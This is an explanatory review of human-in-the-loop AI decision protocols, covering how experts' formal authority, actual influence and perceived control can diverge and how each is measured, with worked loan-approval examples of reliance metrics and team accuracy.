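# Human-in-the-loop AI decision protocols and experts' sense of control

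## What a human-in-the-loop decision protocol is

Banks and hospitals use AI systems that recommend an answer and leave the decision to a person. A decision protocol is the set of rules that sets out when and how the expert and the AI system each contribute, and whose answer is final. The protocol is human-in-the-loop when a person takes part in each decision before it takes effect.

In an invented example, the owner of a small bakery asks her bank for €40,000 to buy a second oven. The bank's AI system processes her accounts and repayment history and estimates an 11 per cent chance that she will default. The bank's limit is 8 per cent, so the system recommends refusal. The loan officer reviewing her file knows that roadworks closed her street for two months last year, which explains most of the fall in her takings, and he approves the loan. His approval is an override, an expert's final decision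 that departs from the AI's recommendation.

The bank could have arranged almost every step of this differently. Its designers had four choices to make.

One way protocols differ is in who judges first. In an AI-first protocol, the expert sees the AI's output together with the case, before judging. The officer followed this protocol, since the file already showed the 11 per cent score when he opened it. Under a human-first protocol, he would have read the accounts and recorded his own answer before seeing the score, and could then have revised his answer. *From Evidence to Decision* (2024) describes these as the two common workflows. It cites earlier experiments in which people decided faster and more confidently when the AI went first, and followed wrong advice less often when they had to commit to an answer before seeing the advice.

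The designers also choose what the officer sees, such as the score alone, the word "refuse", a range instead of a single number, the reasons behind the score, or the system's past record. *Towards a Science of Human-AI Decision Making* (Lai, Chen and colleagues, 2021), a survey of experiments that included loan approval and medical diagnosis, calls these assistance elements. In the standard set-up it describes, the person gets a prediction and may follow or ignore it.

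Protocols may also differ in what they let the officer change. One might let him only accept or reject the system's score. Another might let him remove the two closed months from the takings and have the system recompute the score, or lower the 11 per cent himself. Correcting an input leaves the weighing of the evidence to the system, while adjusting the output replaces the system's weighing with the officer's own.

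Finally, the protocol determines whose decision is final. The officer's approval may settle the matter, or a manager may have to countersign every override. The bank might also send out the system's refusals automatically unless an officer stops them within the hour. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, distinguish an approval requirement, which they call a gate, from a veto window, which they call a switch. A gate holds each decision until a person acts, whereas a switch lets it take effect by default, with the person "on the loop", able to correct the process but not necessary to it. If the officer is too busy to review every file, the unreviewed ones wait under a gate but are decided automatically under a switch.

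Researchers have lacked a common vocabulary for such arrangements. *Human-AI collaboration is not very collaborative yet* (2025), a review of 105 articles, breaks them into small actions that either party may perform, such as predicting, displaying information, modifying the other's output, delegating and deciding. It finds that simple exchanges dominate. Cabitza, Campagner and colleagues (2025), in *Five Degrees of Separation*, define a protocol more broadly, as any integrated set of rules that lays down "how (and if) humans interact with AI supporting tools in decision tasks". The "if" means that a rule keeping AI out of a decision also counts as a protocol, as do rules about which staff may consult the system and for which tasks. Two banks could therefore buy the same model and use it under quite different protocols.

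### Three things that "control" can mean

If the bank assures its officers that they remain in control, it may mean that they have formal authority, actual influence or perceived control. Formal authority is the recognised right to make or overrule the decision. Actual influence is how far the final decision depends on the expert's own judgement, as shown by behaviour. Perceived control is the expert's feeling of being able to determine the decision. An expert can have any one of these without the other two.

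A loan officer might have to press a button before any loan goes out, with two hundred files to clear in a day. If he always follows the system's recommendation and knows that this is all he does, he has formal authority but neither influences the outcomes nor feels that he does.

A branch assistant visits the bakery and rates the premises from one to five. She has no authority over lending, and no sense of control over the decision, because she thinks of the rating as paperwork. But she does influence the decision, because the model gives her rating a lot of weight, and a two instead of a four would turn an approval into a refusal.

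An officer can have perceived control by itself. He might use a slider on his screen to lower the baker's risk to 7 per cent and go home believing that he has made the decision, even though the bank's software discards his adjustment and decides from the original score, and the bank's rules give him no right to object.

Writers on oversight worry most about the first of these cases. Baum and Laux point out that a person who must click "approve" on every decision is fully in the loop under their causal definition, even if he exercises no judgement. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), a book on the law and management of AI, says that approval turns into rubber-stamping when throughput is high. Drawing on earlier research, *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (2026) says that an operator's judgement can weaken while his formal authority stays intact,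 because the system redirects his attention and alters his confidence.

*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) lists three things that turn the right to decide into real influence: understanding of the system, the causal power to change the result, and the motivation to keep paying attention. The book on data governance adds that overriding the system should not hurt the careers of staff whose employer judges them by speed. In *Human-controllable AI*, Liu and Xu (2025) concentrate on causal power. They argue that if a physician disputes an AI diagnosis, the system must let her change it and then put the changed result into effect, a requirement that the slider in the example does not meet.

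A milder form of the slider case is probably more common. *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026), a conceptual paper on advice from large language models, calls it an illusion of control. The user feels free to ignore the advice at any time, even though it has already shaped which options she notices and which criteria she applies. She does have the authority to decide, but she overestimates her own influence on the decision.

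Influence is also hard to measure from agreement alone. An officer who agrees with the system on 95 files out of 100 may have copied all 95 answers, or he might have reached them without it. To address this, Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues (2026) developed measures of AI influence in *Under what influence*. In medical decisions, these measures detected biases that agreement scores had missed.

Perceived control is closely related to what psychologists call the sense of agency, the experience of causing an action and its consequences. Researchers often use the sense of agency to measure perceived control, but the two are not quite the same. *Exploring Collaboration Patterns and Strategies in Human-AI Co-creation* (2025), a review of research on human-computer interaction, says the literature often conflates agency with control. It ties agency to the intention behind an action and control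 to the means of carrying it out. An officer could feel that the decision to approve the baker was his own and still feel that the screen had given him very limited means of carrying it out. According to Fregosi, Natali and Cabitza (2025), in *Judicial Protocols in Diagnostic AI*, most studies measure neither feeling. They use trust, reliance or satisfaction as proxies, although a clinician can trust and follow a system without feeling that the diagnosis was hers.

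### Five families of protocol

Cabitza and colleagues sort protocols into five families, using names borrowed from the design researcher James Pierce. The table applies each family to the bakery loan. The last column shows how many human judgements each family would require for 100 applications, based on their count.

| Family | Name in Cabitza and colleagues | What happens to the application | Human judgements per 100 applications |
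|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | Foreclosure | The bank considers AI too unreliable or too risky for this task. The officer decides from the accounts alone. | 100 |
| AI-first | Traditional | The officer gets the score, and any explanation, along with the file and decides with both in view. | 100 |
| Human-first, or otherwise slowed | Inhibition | The officer records an answer before the score appears, then confirms or revises it. In other versions the system holds back its advice on some cases. | 200 |
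| AI out of the expert's sight | Displacement | The officer decides and never sees the score. If the AI agrees, his answer stands; if it disagrees, a second officer judges the file afresh and her answer settles it. | 100, plus one for each disagreement |
| Full automation | Replacement | The system's answer takes effect and no officer takes part. | 0 |

Human-first protocols take more work because the officer judges every application twice. Hiding the AI's answer from the officer takes less. If the officer and the AI agree on 75 of 100 applications, a second officer judges only the other 25, so the bank needs 125 judgements in total. The second officer's answer settles each disagreement because it gives one side a majority on a yes-or-no question.

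This fourth family separates the three kinds of control in an odd way. In the version that Cabitza and colleagues studied, the first evaluator never learns that the AI disagreed. An officer working under it could feel entirely in charge of the baker's loan even when a colleague's answer had replaced his. He might feel more in control than an officer who successfully overrides a visible score, though nobody seems to have tested this. Cabitza and colleagues measured accuracy, not perceived control, in four studies with medical professionals and trainees, using AI advice that was right in roughly 70 to 84 per cent of cases. The out-of-sight arrangement was the most accurate in three of the four, in a simulation that recombined judgements the participants had already given. The ratings of how far each family makes people dependent on the AI, or reduces their skill, are the researchers' own qualitative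 assessments.

### Why the feeling might matter

The literature gives three reasons why a bank might care whether experts feel in control, even if that feeling can differ from their actual influence. All three rest partly on assumption.

The most practical concern is that experts may refuse to use a system that makes them feel overruled. In *Studying the Potential Effects of Artificial Intelligence on Physician Autonomy*, Grosser, Düvel and colleagues (2025) note that several reviews identify fear of losing autonomy as a barrier to doctors' acceptance of AI. In their own search, they found only seven qualitative studies that touched on the question. Just one deliberately recruited people with experience of medical AI; the others showed participants descriptions or videos of possible systems. The studies therefore provide decent evidence of what doctors expect to dislike, but little evidence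 of whether doctors who feel less in control stop using the software. Much of what participants asked for was formal authority, meaning the final say over diagnosis and treatment. Some expected AI to strengthen their autonomy by confirming their decisions or widening their options.

A second reason concerns responsibility. Fregosi and colleagues argue that clinicians who no longer experience decisions as their own may become less accountable for them. This is a hypothesis, which they offer as the rationale for an experiment that was still collecting data. In a related study, *Theoretical, measured, and subjective responsibility in aided decision making*, Douer and Meyer (2019) examined whether people's sense of responsibility follows their actual contribution. They gave laboratory participants a classification task and automated aids of differing ability, and compared how much participants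 contributed with how responsible they said they felt. Actual contribution made some difference, but Douer and Meyer concluded that the feeling did not rest mainly on it. Participants rated their responsibility, not their control, and the task was not part of their professional work. Still, the result is a reason to hesitate before assuming that people who feel responsible for decisions are the ones who made them.

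The remaining reason is professional skill. An officer who stops judging applications may lose the ability to judge them, which would make his authority to override the system of little use. Participants in the studies that Grosser and colleagues reviewed feared this, particularly for younger doctors, though radiologists in one study thought their work was too varied for it to happen to them. Even if the fear is justified, practice seems more likely than the feeling of control to protect skill. An officer gets practice by working through each file before seeing the score, whether or not he feels in charge. Moving a slider all day may make him feel in charge without giving him any practice. The claim that perceived control preserves skill therefore assumes both that the feeling makes people do more of the thinking and that the thinking preserves the skill.

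### Accuracy alone and together

To tell whether the bank makes better loans, one also needs three figures: the accuracy of the expert alone, the accuracy of the AI alone, and team accuracy, which is the share of final decisions that are correct when the two work under a given protocol. When team accuracy is higher than both other figures, the result is called complementarity.

Suppose the officer alone is right on 80 applications in 100 and the AI on 85, and suppose that their errors are independent. (They often will not be, since a confusing file may mislead both.) They will then both be right on 68 applications and both wrong on 3. They disagree on the other 29, where the AI is right 17 times and the officer 12. Under a human-first protocol the officer has little reason to reconsider when the score confirms his answer, so nearly everything depends on the 29. Writing H for his accuracy,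 A for the AI's, and r for the share of disagreements that he settles correctly,

team accuracy = H × A + r × [H × (1 − A) + (1 − H) × A].

Cabitza and colleagues estimate the accuracy of human-first protocols with a formula of this form. They replace r with a measure of appropriate reliance, which means following the AI's advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong.

An officer who always keeps his first answer scores 80, the same as he would without the AI. One who always defers to the AI scores 85, the same as the AI alone. If he settles disagreements by tossing a coin, he scores 82.5 on average, which is worse than the AI alone. To beat 85, he has to settle more than 17 of the 29 disagreements (about 59 per cent) correctly.

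In this example, the officer who never gives way has the most influence and the lowest accuracy. Perceived control is not in the formula, so with a given AI and these rules, it can affect team accuracy only by changing H or r. For instance, an officer who feels that the decision is his may read the accounts more closely, or he may defend a first answer that he should have dropped.

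## Measuring whether experts feel in control

Researchers who want to know whether a protocol changes perceived control have to measure it separately from accuracy. They either ask people how much control they felt or infer the feeling from a small distortion in how people perceive time. Asking is easier and probably also better for professional decisions, although the answers can be wrong in ways that matter for protocols.

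### Asking the expert

The most detailed questionnaire for AI-supported decisions seems to be the one that Fregosi and colleagues wrote for their experiment with diagnostic systems that offer doctors competing arguments. It consists of 22 statements about the cases a doctor has just worked through. Nine concern influence, meaning how far the system seemed to steer or constrain her. Six concern responsibility for the outcome, and seven concern ownership, or whether the decisions felt like her own. (Influence here is the system's, as the doctor perceived it, and not her own actual influence on the decision.)

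The doctor rates each statement from 1 ("strongly disagree") to 4 ("strongly agree"), with no middle option, or marks it as not applicable. Four statements are worded in the opposite direction from the rest of their part, to guard against people who agree with everything. The statements appear in random order.

Fregosi and colleagues do not give a scoring rule, but researchers usually score such questionnaires by subtracting the answer to each reversed statement from 5, so that a 4 becomes a 1, and then averaging the answers within each part. The table shows eight of the answers an invented physician might give after five cases.

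| Statement, shortened | Part | Her answer | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| The system restricted my ability to decide | Influence | 1 | 1 |
| I could easily ignore the advice | Influence, reversed | 3 | 2 |
| The information shown influenced my decisions | Influence | 4 | 4 |
| I am ready to defend my decisions to a reviewer | Responsibility | 3 | 3 |
| I feel less responsible because I followed the advice | Responsibility, reversed | 2 | 3 |
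| I felt fully in control at every stage | Ownership | 3 | 3 |
| I would have decided much the same without the system | Ownership | 2 | 2 |
| The decisions felt more like the system's than mine | Ownership, reversed | 2 | 3 |

Suppose that a physician's nine influence scores add up to 19, her six responsibility scores to 22 and her seven ownership scores to 18. The averages are then 2.1, 3.7 and 2.6. Since a high influence score means less control, the researcher subtracts the influence average from 5, which gives 2.9. With the influence scores reversed in this way, the average over all 22 statements is 3.0, which suggests that she mostly feels in control. But the separate averages show that she feels much more responsible for her diagnoses than she feels that they were hers, which the overall average does not show.

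Some of the statements seem to measure something other than control. The physician's highest influence score came from agreeing that the information influenced her decisions. But advice is meant to influence decisions, so a doctor who rightly follows an accurate system will have to agree with that statement and disagree that she would have reached the same diagnoses alone. Appropriate reliance on a good system could therefore lower her score even if she felt in charge throughout. Two of the responsibility statements, on whether others would hold her accountable and on who bears legal liability, are mostly about the hospital's rules and the law. Of the 22 statements, the one about feeling fully in control at every stage is probably the closest to perceived control.

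Fregosi and colleagues built the scale because they knew of no validated instrument for measuring the sense of agency in human-computer interaction or clinical decision-making. To validate it, someone would have to show, among other things, that the statements within each part hang together and that scores move when people's real control moves. Nobody appears to have published such a validation since. Its designers also point out that filling it in may change what it measures. Their participants, medical students and clinicians, complete it twice, and the first round may lead them to think about agency during the cases that follow. (The AI recommendations in the experiment are simulated.)

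Other researchers use far fewer questions. *ChatGPT, what am I missing?* (2026), a study of how people use AI to prepare for a negotiation, measures decision agency with three items on seven-point scales. They cover whether participants felt in control of the preparation, whether they could choose which suggestions to use, revise or ignore, and whether the system constrained them (reverse-scored). Three more items measure ownership, including one about feeling responsible for the content. Fregosi and colleagues instead include control under ownership and measure responsibility separately. Two studies that group these feelings differently could therefore report opposite effects on "ownership" even if their participants felt the same.

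The Sense of Agency Scale of Tapal and colleagues measures a person's sense of agency in general. *Preserving Sense of Agency* (Yang, Patel and colleagues, 2025) describes the scale as validated and bases six items on it, covering control, intention, predictability of outcomes, free will, decision making and responsibility. The scale is about the person, whereas the 22 statements are about a particular set of decisions and a particular system, so its validation does not settle whether the 22 statements work. It does not automatically cover the six rewritten items either. Those items were at least consistent with one another, with a Cronbach's alpha of 0.85 out of a possible 1 (alpha measures how closely the answers to different items move together). A high alpha suggests that the items measure something in common, but it cannot show that they measure control.

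Yang and colleagues used their six items with 21 people at an American university, who watched a short video of a household robot and imagined using four versions of it. The participants were not experts in anything relevant, and no robot did anything for them, so its accuracy could not affect their ratings. Compared with a robot that the user steers by remote control, a robot that acts by itself on the user's own program had a predicted rating of perceived control about 0.9 points lower on a five-point scale. The rating was 2.0 points lower for a robot steered by an outside operator and 1.9 lower for a fully autonomous robot with the manufacturer's program. People seemed to mind someone else's involvement more than they minded automation. It is far from certain that this carries over to lending, but if it does, a bank might preserve more perceived control by letting officers write the rules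 that its system applies than by making the system do less.

### Inferring control from the perception of time

When someone chooses to press a button and the press causes a beep, they usually judge the gap between the two to be shorter than it was. Patrick Haggard and colleagues reported this effect in 2002 and called it intentional binding. On the standard interpretation, the more someone underestimates the gap, the stronger their sense of agency. The method is attractive because people do not have to judge their own control, and they are unlikely to guess which answer the researcher hopes for.

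*Replicating and Applying a Neuro-Cognitive Experimental Technique in HCI Research* (Coyle, 2013) describes an experiment with 19 participants in which a beep always came 250 milliseconds after the participant's action. On average, participants perceived the gap as 207 milliseconds when they pressed a button, a binding of 43 milliseconds, and as 141 milliseconds when they tapped their own arm. Coyle took this to mean that tapping one's skin gives a greater sense of control than pressing a key.

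One of the two common ways to collect such judgements is the Libet clock, named after the neuroscientist Benjamin Libet. The participant watches a hand sweep quickly round a dial and reports where it stood when she pressed a key or heard a beep. Suppose she presses at 1,000 milliseconds and the beep follows at 1,250. The researcher knows her ordinary errors from other trials. On average, she places a press with no beep 5 milliseconds too early and a beep she did not cause 10 milliseconds too late. When the press causes the beep, she places the press at 1,010 and the beep at 1,232. After correcting for her ordinary errors, her estimate of the press has shifted 15 milliseconds towards the beep, and her estimate of the beep has shifted 28 milliseconds towards the press. The total binding is 43 milliseconds, about what Coyle found with the button.

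With interval estimation, the participant states how long the gap was. If it lasted 250 milliseconds and she says 200, her error is −50 milliseconds. This method is quicker and leaves her eyes free for another task, but it cannot show whether the action seemed later or the beep seemed earlier.

Coyle also used interval estimation in an experiment closer to the problem of AI assistance. Participants used a mouse to hit targets on a screen while the computer pulled the pointer towards the target, at four levels from no help to very obvious help. People kept their sense of agency up to a certain level of help but lost some of it beyond that, even though the computer had correctly identified what they were trying to do and was helping them do it. This suggests that accurate help can still reduce the feeling of control, at least for a task that takes a second or so.

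Later work suggests that binding, the perceived shortening of the time between an action and its effect, is a less direct measure of agency than it seemed. *Reconceptualizing the sense of agency* (Kong, 2026) cites findings that causality, predictability and spatial attention may also produce binding, and notes that binding often does not correlate with people's own ratings of agency. *Forced Yet Free* (Toida, 2026) adds that binding occurs between a mechanical cause and its effect, where nobody intends anything, and that voluntary movements do not always produce more binding than passive ones. If so, a short perceived gap might only mean that a person expected the effect to follow.

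Researchers also cannot measure binding over the long delays involved in loans and diagnoses. The officer in the bakery example may spend ten minutes reading the accounts, and the bank may wait three years to learn whether his approval was a mistake. The only gap in his work short enough to use is the fraction of a second between his click and the message "approved" on the screen. Strong binding there would suggest that he felt he made the message appear, but he could feel this just as strongly after copying the system's recommendation without reading the file.

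Didion, Garaialde and Coyle (2026), in *Judgement and the Feeling of Agency When Instructing a Computer to Act*, used both methods with the same participants, who were members of the public recruited online. The main experiment had 47 participants after exclusions. In each trial, a participant pressed a key, and 300 to 700 milliseconds later a synthetic voice said "left" or "right". After another 200 to 600 milliseconds, a ghost on the screen moved in that direction and won or lost ten points. In one condition, participants chose the direction with an arrow key, and the computer always followed their choice. In the other, they pressed the space bar, and the computer chose at random. After each trial, participants estimated the length of one of the two delays. After 18 trials, they also rated, from 0 to 4, how much they had caused the ghost's movement.

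Participants judged the gap between key press and voice to be relatively short, with an average error of −42 milliseconds after correction for the gap's real length. For the gap between voice and movement, the corrected error was +31 milliseconds, which did not differ significantly from zero. Didion and colleagues conclude that people had an instinctive feeling of agency over the computer's first response but not over the ghost's movement, which was the part that won them points. Being able to choose the direction made no detectable difference to how people judged either gap, but it made a large difference to their ratings. People mostly said they had caused the movement when they had chosen the direction, and mostly said they had not when the computer had chosen, even if the ghost won points for them.

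Corrected timing errors of this kind normally average about zero across all trials, so if the error for one gap is negative, the error for the other is almost bound to be positive. The solid finding is therefore the difference of more than 70 milliseconds between the gaps, not how far either error lies from zero. Part of that difference may arise because the participant's own key press starts one gap and the computer's voice starts the other. In an earlier experiment by the same researchers, with 35 people and an extra beep after the key press, the perceived gaps also grew longer, relative to the real ones, with each step away from the participant's own action. The uncorrected errors followed a similar pattern.

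In this experiment, people's ratings followed their real control but their time judgements did not, which supports asking people how much control they feel. But the ghost moved at once and in plain view, so participants could easily see whether it had moved as they directed. The computer gave no advice, and the task required no expertise. A loan officer who adjusts a score often has no comparable way to check the effect.

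### Agency over the decision itself

Binding experiments mostly concern movements and their effects, but a protocol mainly affects what happens before the expert clicks. Kong therefore separates three levels of agency. Outcome-level agency is the feeling of having caused something in the world, and action-level agency is the feeling of controlling one's own movement. Decision-level agency is the experience of originating a decision and committing to it, whether or not any action follows. According to Kong, most research in the field concerns the outcome level, and almost none concerns the decision level.

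Suppose the loan officer's manager tells him to approve the bakery loan. He moves the mouse without difficulty and sees the money go out, so he should have a normal sense of agency over the click and the payment, but he may have no sense that he decided anything. A binding experiment could well miss this loss of decision-level agency, and so could a questionnaire item such as "I caused the loan to go out". For an expert working with an AI system, decision-level agency is surely the part that matters most.

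Kong's framework is a conceptual argument and offers no questionnaire that others have tested. She cites an experiment by Lopez-Sola and colleagues (2021), in which people who believed their thoughts had triggered a sound reported about as much agency as people who believed their movements had. This suggests that people can at least report a sense of agency without moving.

Toida further divides the experience of choosing into "I decided", "I could have chosen something else" and "nobody guided me", which are different claims, though they may go together. An officer who finds the system's case for refusal overwhelming might say that he decided, admit that the system guided him, and doubt that he could reasonably have chosen otherwise. The 22 statements used by Fregosi and colleagues include versions of all three claims, so this officer would score somewhere in the middle of the scale, as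 would one with no strong feelings about any of them.

### Feeling in control without having it

Magicians regularly use a technique called forcing, which gives people the experience of a free choice while the magician controls the result. A performer may guide a spectator towards a particular card, or may let her choose freely between two piles and then keep or discard the chosen pile, depending on where the card is. Toida reviews experiments by Pailhès and Kuhn (2020) and others in which spectators still felt free choice and agency when performers used several of these techniques. His paper is theoretical, and the spectators were not making professional decisions.

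Both kinds of forcing have plausible counterparts in a bank. If the screen puts "refuse" first and in bold, the officer is more likely to refuse, though the other option remains. If the software discards his adjustment, as in the earlier slider example, the choice feels real but makes no difference. The influence statements in the 22-item scale would detect neither unless the officer noticed, because they cover whether the system seemed to steer him. A low influence score can therefore mean either that the system didn't steer him or that it steered him so well that he didn't notice.

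Controls that do nothing provide a more direct test. In *The illusion of control*, Vaccaro and colleagues (2018) gave people a slider that supposedly set how popular the posts in a Twitter feed would be. People were more satisfied with the feed when they had the slider, even when it only shuffled the posts. They readily found reasons to think that mismatched posts fit the setting. The main result was about satisfaction, which is a proxy for feeling in control, though writers on interfaces often take the study as evidence that fake controls produce this feeling.

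In *Placebo Effect of Control Settings in Feeds Are Not Always Strong*, Hsu, Koshy, Vaccaro and colleagues (2025) tested the idea again with 762 people from a representative panel of American adults and found a smaller effect. Participants had no slider, a working slider or a fake one, and they rated how in control and how satisfied they felt. The fake slider raised satisfaction only slightly, and a follow-up with 123 Twitter users found the same small effect.

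Hsu and colleagues also considered four explanations for why a fake slider could increase satisfaction. People might expect the slider to improve the feed and then see what they expected. They might also enjoy clicking, value having the option even if they never used it, or like the variety of a shuffled feed. Only the first explanation matched the data, since satisfaction rose only among people who used the slider. This is some reason to doubt that an officer who never presses an override button feels much better for having it. The evidence is weak, however, because a social media feed has no right answer and these participants had no professional standing to protect.

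There is stronger evidence that people are generally not so easy to fool. In *Does Choice Cause an Illusion of Control?*, Klusowski, Small and Simmons ran 17 experiments with 10,825 participants to test whether choosing among identical options, such as lottery tickets with the same chance of winning, makes people feel more likely to get what they want. It rarely did, unless the choice really improved their chances. The experiments measured people's confidence in a good outcome. A spectator can feel that she freely picked a card without thinking that her pick will bring her luck, so these results are compatible with the ones on forcing. They suggest that offering experts more choices will not by itself convince them that their decisions turn out better.

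The experiments suggest that a questionnaire is most trustworthy when people can see what their actions do. A researcher could easily check this for the 22-item scale by giving half of a group of loan officers a slider that changes the score and the other half one that does nothing, then comparing their answers. If both groups gave the same answers, the scale would be measuring how the screen looks. The researcher would still need behavioural measures to establish how much either group had actually decided.

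### Responsibility beside an AI

Many studies ask people how responsible they feel, but it is risky to read the answers as a measure of control, as one recent result shows. In *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026) asked 1,801 people from an online panel to read short stories about a bank. In each story, a person processes loan applications with either a colleague or an AI system. An investigation later finds that the team made a mistake, such as discriminating against applicants or lending more than clients could repay, but the story does not reveal which member caused it. Participants then divided the responsibility between the two members on a slider from 0 to 100.

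People assigned more responsibility to the human member when the partner was an AI. The table gives the average share.

| Experiment | Whose responsibility | Beside an AI | Beside a colleague |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, discrimination | Participant's own | 47.8 | 40.8 |
| 2, falsified client data | Another employee's | about 65 | 51.4 |
| 2, filing error | Another employee's | 65.0 | 53.8 |
| 3, excessive loans | Participant's own | 58.9 | 48.5 |
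| 4, discrimination | Participant's own | 55.6 | 45.3 |
| 4, discrimination | Another employee's | 64.1 | 55.1 |

The difference is in the same direction in every experiment, even though people usually prefer to shift blame away from themselves. In the first experiment, the difference was fairly small, and answers varied much more when people worked with an AI than when they worked with a colleague. This suggests that people disagreed about how to treat a machine as a partner.

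Nyilasy and colleagues think people see an AI as tightly constrained, and so see the human as the one who could have acted differently. In the second experiment, participants rated how autonomous each team member was. These ratings statistically accounted for about 5 points of the 12-point effect on responsibility. This is an association, since the researchers did not vary autonomy directly. Two rival explanations, that working with an AI threatens people's self-worth and that people see less of a mind in it, did not account for the effect.

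The slider itself may affect the results. It makes participants divide a fixed amount of responsibility between the human and the AI, so whatever they withhold from the AI goes to the human. Someone who thinks it silly to blame software will move the slider towards herself without feeling any more responsible. The experiments show how people divide blame between a human and a machine, but they show less clearly how responsible people feel.

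None of the four experiments measured perceived control. The autonomy ratings come closest, but they compare two characters in a story, not participants' own experience of deciding. The participants were lay people who made no loan decisions, and the AI was imaginary, with no stated accuracy. They learned of a mistake after it had happened and judged who should answer for it, not whether they felt in control while deciding. A person can easily feel responsible without feeling in control, or the reverse. A senior doctor who was asleep when a junior colleague made an error may still feel responsible for it. A loan officer may feel entirely free to override the score and still think the bank is responsible for the losses because it set the lending policy.

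Douer and Meyer similarly found in earlier work that people's sense of responsibility did not depend mainly on what they had contributed. Working with an AI under such protocols may make experts feel more responsible but less in control. Nyilasy and colleagues warn that employees may bear the blame for the system's errors. A loan officer in that position would feel more responsible for loans he felt less able to decide, and a study that used responsibility as a proxy for control would wrongly conclude that the protocol had helped him.

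## Measuring how much experts actually decide, and how accurate the result is

A questionnaire can show that a loan officer feels in charge, but measuring how much the decisions depend on him requires examining the decisions themselves. Asking him how much he relies on the system is a poor substitute. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people's ratings of their own reliance accounted for only about 18 per cent of the variation in how often they followed the AI.

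Researchers have developed several behavioural measures but have not agreed on a standard set. Lai and colleagues wrote in 2021 that such metrics were at an early stage. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 later experiments and still found little consensus.

### Agreement and switching

The simplest measure is the agreement rate:

agreement rate = final decisions that match the AI's recommendation ÷ all decisions.

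The rate at which an officer agrees with the system doesn't show who decided, since the officer may have reached the same answer independently. It also doesn't show how good the decisions were. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) gives the example of an AI that is right two thirds of the time and people who follow it two thirds of the time. At that same agreement rate, all of their final decisions are correct if they reject only wrong recommendations, but just a third are correct if they reject only correct ones.

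To see whether the AI changed anyone's mind, a researcher needs to know what the person thought beforehand. Under a human-first protocol, she can calculate the switch rate:

switch rate = switches to the AI's answer ÷ cases of initial disagreement.

*Knowing About Knowing* (2023) and *Adjust for Trust* (2025) both define the switch rate as the share of disagreements with the system in which the person gives way. Campagner and colleagues divide by all recommendations instead, which gives much lower figures. If an officer disagrees with the system on 28 files out of 100 and gives way on 14 of them, the switch rate is 50 per cent on the usual definition but 14 per cent on theirs. Readers who compare studies have to check which definition each study uses.

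### Weight of advice

Many decisions are about an amount, and an officer can then move part of the way towards the AI. Suppose he would lend a customer €20,000, the system recommends €30,000, and he settles on €24,000. The weight of advice measures how far he moved as a share of how far he could have moved:

weight of advice = (final − first) ÷ (advice − first) = (24,000 − 20,000) ÷ (30,000 − 20,000) = 0.4.

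The weight is a very direct measure of the AI's actual influence. A weight of 0 means that the officer ignored the advice, and a weight of 1 means that he adopted it. Here the weight is 0.4, so the AI contributed 40 per cent of the final figure and the officer 60 per cent.

If the officer reacts to the advice by lowering his figure to €16,000, the weight is −0.4. Some researchers, including Campagner and colleagues, write the formula with absolute values, which would change this to 0.4, as if he had followed the advice. When his first figure equals the advice, the formula divides by zero, and when the two are very close, a small change produces a very large weight. Averages can hide differences in behaviour. An officer who always moves 40 per cent of the way has the same average as one who adopts the advice completely on four files out of ten and ignores it on the other six.

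When the expert and the AI initially disagree on a yes-or-no decision, the weight the expert gives the advice can only be 0 or 1, so its average is the switch rate. Neither measure accounts for whether the advice was good.

### Relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance

Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, split disagreements between the expert and the AI by who was right. Relative AI reliance, r, covers cases in which the expert is initially wrong and the AI is right, and relative self-reliance, s, covers the reverse.

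r = switches to the correct answer ÷ cases where only the AI was right

s = correct answers kept ÷ cases where only the expert was right

Both run from 0 to 1, and an expert with perfect judgement about when to give way would score 1 on each. (In the earlier bakery example, r stood for the share of all disagreements that the officer settled correctly. From here on it has the narrower meaning.)

Two numbers are necessary because anything that makes experts more deferential tends to raise r and lower s. If a bank tells its officers to trust the system more, they will accept more good advice and more bad advice.

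### Team accuracy in a worked example

Suppose a bank separately tests an officer and an AI system on 1,000 old applications for which it knows whether approval or refusal was correct. Both are right on 660 and both are wrong on 60. Only the officer is right on 90, and only the AI is right on 190. The officer therefore gets 660 + 90 = 750 right, and the AI gets 660 + 190 = 850.

The officer now sees the AI's answers and may revise his own. Assume that he never changes an answer that the AI shares. The 660 then stay right and the 60 stay wrong, so everything depends on the 280 disagreements. He keeps a share s of the 90 answers on which he was right, and he corrects a share r of the 190 on which he was wrong:

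final number correct = 660 + 90s + 190r.

With s = 0.7 and r = 0.6, this comes to 660 + 63 + 114 = 837. The table shows where each application ends up.

| Officer's first answer | AI's answer | What the officer does | Final answer | Applications |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Keeps his answer | Right | 660 |
| Right | Wrong | Keeps his answer | Right | 63 |
| Right | Wrong | Switches | Wrong | 27 |
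| Wrong | Right | Switches | Right | 114 |
| Wrong | Right | Keeps his answer | Wrong | 76 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Keeps his answer | Wrong | 60 |

The officer makes 87 more correct decisions with the AI than he would without it, but the bank would have got 13 more correct decisions still if the AI had decided alone. The bank could not have learned this from his agreement rate of 86.1 per cent or his switch rate of 50.4 per cent.

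In this example, the officer's rate of over-reliance also depends on how the term is defined. *Adjust for Trust* considers only initial disagreements, so the rate would be 27 out of 90, or 30 per cent. In what Raees and Papangelis call the traditional view, over-reliance means ending up with the AI's wrong answer, whatever one thought before. The rate would then be 27 + 60 out of the AI's 150 errors, or 58 per cent, even though the officer made 60 of those mistakes without any help.

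### What it takes to beat the AI

The team does better than the AI alone when 660 + 90s + 190r is more than 850. Subtracting 660 and rearranging gives the break-even point:

90s = 190(1 − r).

The left side is the number of correct overrides and the right side is the number of mistaken ones. In the example they are 63 and 76, which is where the shortfall of 13 comes from. If s stays at 0.7, the officer breaks even when r reaches about 0.67. If r stays at 0.6, he needs an s of about 0.84. Even if he never abandons a correct answer, he has to accept more than 53 per cent of the AI's good corrections. An increase of 0.1 in r is worth 19 decisions and the same increase in s is worth 9, because there are more than twice as many cases in which only the AI is right. (These thresholds move when the AI improves.)

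Beating the officer alone is much easier. It only requires 190r to exceed 90(1 − s), so when s = 0.7, an r of 0.15 is enough.

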